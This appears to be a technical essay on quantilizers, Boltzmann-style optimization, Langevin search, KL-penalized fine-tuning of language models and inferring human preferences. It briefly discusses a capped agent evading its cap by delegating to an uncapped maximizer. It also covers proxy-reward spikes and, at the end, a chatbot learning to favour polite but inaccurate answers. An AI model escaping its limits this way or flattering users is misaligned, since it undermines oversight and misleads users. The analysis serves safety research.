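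A capped agent might also hand its task to an uncapped one. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if the base distribution makes delegation very unlikely. If one base action in a million builds a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of building one in each decision.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Sampling is easy at moderate q, since the agent only has to draw until an option passes a threshold. Finding a base distribution that people can trust is harder. A model trained on human text can imitate malicious or deceptive writers, and if the resulting plans score well, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 can choose them a thousand times as often as the model would on its own.

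## Do real search processes, trained models and people follow the model?

Some search procedures would produce the Boltzmann distribution if they ran long enough, and one common way of training language models would produce it if the training were perfect. With limited time and imperfect training, the results can be far from it.

### Climbing with noise

Langevin dynamics is a search that keeps taking small steps towards higher utility while random noise pushes it around. In continuous time, its position X follows

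dX = ∇g(X) dt + √(2/β) dB,

where ∇g is the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. A higher β means less noise. In the long run, the probability density at x becomes proportional to exp(βg(x)), as for a Boltzmann optimizer with a uniform base, provided that Z is finite. To get a different smooth base p, one adds the gradient of ln p(x), divided by β, to ∇g.

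A search process can take a very long time to reach the Boltzmann distribution. Suppose two hills have peak utilities of 0.9 and 1.0, and the pass between them is at 0.5. A search at the top of the lower hill has to lose 0.4 in utility before it can climb the higher one, and only noise can push it downhill. The typical waiting time grows like exp(0.4β).

In a landscape with many hills, the best route between x and y is the one whose lowest point is highest. Let h(x, y) be the utility at that lowest point. The dominant energy barrier E is the largest value of g(x) + g(y) − h(x, y) − g* over all pairs of options. For the two hills, E is 0.4. Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, use the result that at large β, the search approaches its long-run distribution at a rate that shrinks roughly like exp(−βE).

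The table applies this to the two hills, assuming that they have the same shape and that the waiting time is exactly exp(0.4β).

| β | Typical time to cross | Higher hill in the long run | Higher hill after a million time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 73% | 73% |
| 20 | 3,000 | 88% | 88% |
| 50 | 490 million | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 99.995% | below 0.000001% |

With a million time units, the search at β = 20 finds the higher hill far more often than the search at β = 100, although the Boltzmann formula ranks β = 100 above β = 20.

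Kontoyiannis and Meyn calculated the rate at which the search settles for a standard test function with two equally good optima and a barrier of about 1.03. The rate was 5.3 per unit of time at β = 0.1 and 0.019 at β = 5, which is almost 300 times slower. By symmetry, each optimum has half the probability in the long-run distribution. But when they started the search at a fixed point with β = 5 and stopped it once it came close to either optimum, it rarely ended at the one across the barrier.

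### Cooling slowly enough

Simulated annealing is meant to avoid this trap by starting with a lot of noise and gradually reducing it, so β rises during the search. In 1988 Bruce Hajek worked out how slowly β must rise when there are finitely many states. To get from any peak other than the best to somewhere higher, the search must first accept some minimum drop in utility. Let D be the largest of these minimum drops. If β rises as ln(t)/c, where t is time, the search is sure to reach the best options in the limit only if c is at least D.

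A rough calculation shows why. At time t, the chance of escaping the worst trap per unit of time is about exp(−βD), which equals t^(−D/c). If c is at least D, these chances add up to infinity, so the search eventually escapes. If c is smaller, the total is finite, and the search may stay trapped forever.

For the two hills, D is 0.4, so β can rise no faster than ln(t)/0.4. At that speed it reaches 50 after 490 million time units and 100 after 2.4 × 10¹⁷, the same as the crossing times in the table. Annealing removes the risk of permanent trapping, but reaching a high β still takes a very long time.

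In machine learning, the gradient is often estimated from only part of the data. De Bortoli and Desolneux study Langevin dynamics with such estimates and show that with enough data and a large β, the limiting distribution lies on optima of the true objective, though not necessarily on all of them. Their proof involves what they call a thermodynamic barrier, which concerns where the long-run distribution lies. They distinguish it from the kinetic barrier in Hajek's result, which governs whether the search can get there.

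### Exploring first and refining later

Kontoyiannis and Meyn argue that annealing wastes effort because it uses the same noisy process both to find the right hill and to locate its exact top. Their method runs N independent searches at a fixed, fairly low β, takes the best point any of them visited, and climbs from there without noise. The final climb is fast because its duration grows only with ln(1/ε), where ε is the allowed shortfall from the best utility.

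Suppose the chance of failure must be at most δ, and let L = ln(1/δ). A single noisy search has to end within ε of the top. Its long-run chance of missing by more than ε is roughly exp(−βε), so it needs β = L/ε and takes about exp(LE/ε) time to settle. If a noiseless climb follows, the noisy search only has to reach the right hill. If every option outside the target region falls short of the best by at least η, then β = L/η is enough. With N searches, each can fail with probability δ^(1/N), which lowers the required β by a further factor of N.

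| Method | Approximate total time |
|---|---|
| One search at fixed β | exp(LE/ε) |
| Simulated annealing | exp(LE/ε) |
| N searches, keeping the best result | N exp(LE/(εN)) |
| N searches, then a climb from the best point | N exp(LE/(ηN)), plus a multiple of ln(1/ε) |

For annealing, E is the constant in the cooling schedule, which must be somewhat above the barrier. On the two hills, η is 0.1, because any option worth more than 0.9 lies on the higher hill. With δ = 5% and ε = 0.001, the exponent is about 1,200 for annealing and 12 for a single search followed by a climb. These approximations are reliable only when β is large, which requires N to be much smaller than L.

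The experiments required a result within 0.00001 of the best value in 95% of runs, and measured work in seconds of estimated computing time. On the function with two optima, the new method needed 0.05 seconds and annealing needed 2.2 seconds. On the Griewank function, which has many shallow local optima, the new method succeeded within about a second over a wide range of β, while annealing failed 76% of the time after 89 seconds and 37% of the time after 446 seconds. On the two-dimensional Rastrigin function, which has 3,969 local optima, annealing never succeeded in 200 trials, even with 416 seconds.

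The theory predicted the best β much less reliably. On the function with two optima, it suggested 0.25, but 0.04 worked best. On the ten-dimensional Rastrigin function, it erred in the opposite direction, suggesting about 0.04 when the best value was about 0.45.

The theory also doesn't show how dimension affects running time. The Rastrigin function has the same barrier in any number of dimensions, and Kontoyiannis and Meyn prove that the search settles at the same rate in all of them. Yet the running time rose from a fraction of a second in two dimensions to about a minute in five and 8.7 hours in ten, because the region around the best option holds a far smaller share of the probability in ten dimensions than in two.

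### What a high β means for a search

Reducing the noise in a Langevin search raises its β but can make the actual result worse, because β describes the distribution that the search would eventually reach. The best searches in these experiments explored at a β well below 1 and then, in effect, made it infinite. No single β describes the output of such a search. It finds nearly the best point on a hill, but which hill it ends on depends on where it started and how long it explored.

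This matters for the proxy that Cross and colleagues built by adding a thin spike of utility at one of the worst options. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with a tolerance of 0.1 and larger errors allowed on 1% of the options, the spike took over at β = 157. To reach the spike, a Langevin search that starts among the good options, which have a proxy value of 0.95, would first have to cross a point with a proxy value of 0. At β = 157 this takes about exp(149), or 10⁶⁵, units of time. The search would therefore stay among the good options even at values of β far above the one at which the formula predicts that the spike takes over.

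A different search would find the spike easily. The spike covers about one in 300 of the options, and a noiseless climb from any of them leads straight to the top. A search that makes such climbs from a thousand random points and keeps the best result would almost certainly choose the disaster. An estimate of when a proxy becomes dangerous therefore has to account for how the agent searches, as well as f, g and p.

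### Fine-tuning with a KL penalty

Language models are a more direct test, because developers often train them to maximize expected reward minus 1/β for each nat of KL divergence from a base model. The exact optimum of this objective is π_β if the trained model can represent any distribution.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works this out for tasks where an answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The optimum is right 90% of the time at β = 4.4 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and at β = 2.2 if the base model is right half the time. Dymetman recommends specifying the target success rate instead of β, because the same β gives very different success rates with different base models.

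By the earlier proof that π_β is optimal, a trained model's score on the training objective falls short of the maximum by exactly the model's KL divergence from π_β, divided by β. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same identity for sequences of decisions. At β = 10, a shortfall of 0.01 means a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, and the trained model closely resembles the Boltzmann optimizer. At β = 1,000, where the penalty is weaker, the same shortfall means a divergence of 10 nats, so a model that nearly maximizes the objective can still behave very differently from the Boltzmann optimizer.

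*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how close trained models come to the Boltzmann optimum. If a model is the exact optimum for its reward, the log ratio of its probabilities to the base model's equals β times the reward, plus a constant for each prompt. These log ratios then add in the same way as rewards. One can therefore predict the model that training on a weighted sum of rewards would produce by combining the log ratios of models trained on the separate rewards.

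Hamidieh and colleagues tested such predictions mostly on versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. For mathematics problems with rewards for both correctness and length, the prediction came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and 15 tokens of its average length. For models trained on the scores of reward models, the predicted gain in reward was between 78% and 108% of the actual gain. They describe the errors as often comparable to the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. When the models had learned from their own answers, the predicted model was closer to the trained model than the base model was for every combined reward.

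Direct preference optimization, which here used a fixed set of answers, gave a different result. The formula predicted the reward correctly, but its predicted distribution was closer to the trained model than the base model was in only 13 of 32 cases. So a model can reach the predicted reward without having the predicted distribution.

Hamidieh and colleagues also found evidence against an exact fit. Across 20 models trained on different rewards, the log ratios varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards. The two numbers would be equal if each model were the exact optimum for its reward at the same β. In some experiments, the training method ignored the scale of the reward, so the nominal β didn't determine how far the model moved, and they had to scale up the combined log ratios. The additive pattern is still a useful approximation for small models, but they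 haven't tested it on large models or much longer training.

### Why trained models lose variety

When rewards are right-or-wrong, the Boltzmann formula keeps the odds between correct answers the same as in the base model, as in the earlier example of the two proofs. It also makes a correct answer more likely on every problem that the base model sometimes gets right, so the chance of at least one success in many attempts can't fall below the base model's at any β.

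But Dymetman cites several studies in which it did fall, even though the chance of success in a single attempt rose. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that without a KL penalty, answers keep getting less varied during training. The penalty preserves some variety but lowers accuracy on the training problems.

Dymetman explains the loss with a model too simple to represent the Boltzmann distribution. The model writes sequences of three symbols, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The model picks the last symbol based only on the middle one. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the base model produces one of them about 35% of the time.

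At β = 5, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating the previous symbol. At β = 10, it puts 97% on 000 alone. The true Boltzmann optimizer would spread nearly all its probability over the nine correct sequences in their original proportions, with about 49% on the six other than 000, 111 and 222. The simple model could have come much closer to this distribution, but only by making more mistakes, which the objective penalizes far more than lost variety at high β.

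Dymetman also gave the model both earlier symbols as input, so that it could represent the ideal distribution. Training from the base model still collapsed at high β, but starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The result therefore depends on the path training takes, even when the objective has a single best solution that the model can represent.

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study REINFORCE, the basic method that follows the gradient of expected reward, with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each answer. They give an example in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. They prove that expected reward rises throughout training, but the chance of the best answer first becomes exponentially small, and training then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL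 penalty doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal result is also too weak to stop the drop.

A smaller example shows how a model's best answer can become less likely even as the model improves. Suppose the model gives the best answer, worth 1, one time in six, a good answer, worth 0.9, four times in six, and a bad one, worth 0, one time in six. The average reward is 0.77. In a Boltzmann optimizer, as β rises, the log probability of each answer changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the average, which is 0.23 for the best answer and 0.13 for the good one. REINFORCE multiplies this difference by the answer's current probability before adjusting that answer's parameter. The adjustment is 0.04 for the best answer and 0.09 for the good one, so the good answer becomes more likely relative to the best. After normalization, the best answer becomes slightly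 less likely at first. In this example, its probability recovers once the bad answer has become rare.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose training with a strong penalty, making the result the new reference model, and repeating. If each round found its exact optimum, ten rounds at β = 1 would give the same distribution as a single round at β = 10, because each round multiplies the probabilities by a factor of exp(g). But each of the ten rounds is much easier to solve than the single one. For models that learn only a final layer on top of fixed features, they prove that several training methods with such resets reach nearly optimal reward in a number of steps that depends on how often the base model gives the best answer.

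Other researchers change the objective. FlowRL, a method mentioned in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), learns an estimate of the partition function and trains the model towards the Boltzmann distribution itself. The same paper describes the loss of variety as still widespread in practice.

### The price of an exact sample

One could skip training and sample from π_β directly, but this can take a lot of computation. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) considers an algorithm that can draw texts from the base model but learns the reward only of finished texts. It proves that the time needed to come close to π_β must, in the worst case, grow with a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more likely some texts are under π_β than under the base model.

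If rewards lie between 0 and 1, π_β can multiply a text's probability by at most exp(β), and in the paper's hard case the coefficient can be about that large. The time a sampler needs may then grow exponentially with β, as a Langevin search's does, until the sampler is in effect trying every text. A value function predicts from a partial text how well it can turn out. This lets a sampler avoid the search, but someone first has to compute or learn the function.

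### Do current training recipes keep the penalty?

Dymetman notes that GRPO, the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, includes a KL penalty, but that some researchers proposed dropping the penalty in 2025 because they considered it too restrictive for long chains of reasoning. According to Huang and colleagues, KL penalties are still widely used, but the recipes for leading open models differ even in which objective they optimize. They also mention recipes, including DeepSeek's, that keep a penalty but reset the reference model during training.

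Each of these choices changes what β means. With a fixed reference model, β sets the distribution that training aims at. With resets, the total optimization relative to the original base model also depends on the number of rounds. Without a penalty, every distribution over correct answers scores equally well on the objective, so the outcome depends on the starting point, the training method and when training stops. One can still fit a β to the resulting model, but the fit may not predict how the model would change with more training.

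### People

Luce proposed his choice rule as a description of human behaviour. Pitis defends the Boltzmann form as a rule that designers should give to artificial agents, and that defence doesn't depend on how people choose. But AI researchers also rely on the form to describe people. Pitis lists models of human behaviour among its uses, along with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options. Researchers use that model to turn people's comparisons of answers into a reward for training.

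Testing the formula takes at least three options, because any choice frequency between two options fits some β. Under the formula, someone who chooses A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, should choose A over C 90% of the time. With Thurstone's normal errors, the figure is 91%. Telling the two predictions apart would take a few thousand repeated choices by a person whose tastes never changed.

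The two models' predictions differ more for rare mistakes, which matters when an analyst infers preferences from behaviour. If a person has normally distributed errors and β times the difference in utility is 8, they choose the worse option once in 190,000 times. An analyst who assumes the Boltzmann formula would infer a value of about 12 from that rate and overstate the strength of the preference by half.

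Similar options cause errors in inferred preferences even for everyday choices. Suppose the traveller in Debreu's example still takes the train half the time once a second bus is available, and splits the other half equally between the two buses. With a uniform base distribution, the analyst would conclude that the traveller values the train 0.69/β more than either bus, although the traveller is indifferent between all three.

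More data doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake each time. A commuter who would prefer the train but wrongly believes it is slow might take the bus 80% of the time. The fitted model would rate the bus 1.39/β higher than the train, and further observations would only make this wrong estimate more precise. The formula treats mistakes as independent noise around the person's true preferences, so it can't represent a false belief unless the analyst adds one to the model.

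A person's β can also differ from one kind of judgement to another. Suppose someone rating a chatbot's answers notices tone at a glance but finds accuracy hard to check. The rater values a polite tone at 1 and accuracy at 2, but β is 3 for tone and only 1 for accuracy. When two answers differ only in tone, the rater picks the polite one 95% of the time, and when they differ only in accuracy, the accurate one 88% of the time. A developer who fits both sets of choices with β = 1 would infer that politeness is worth 3 and accuracy 2. If the developer then trained a chatbot on these values, stronger optimization would make it favour polite, inaccurate answers over blunt, accurate ones, the opposite of what the rater wants.
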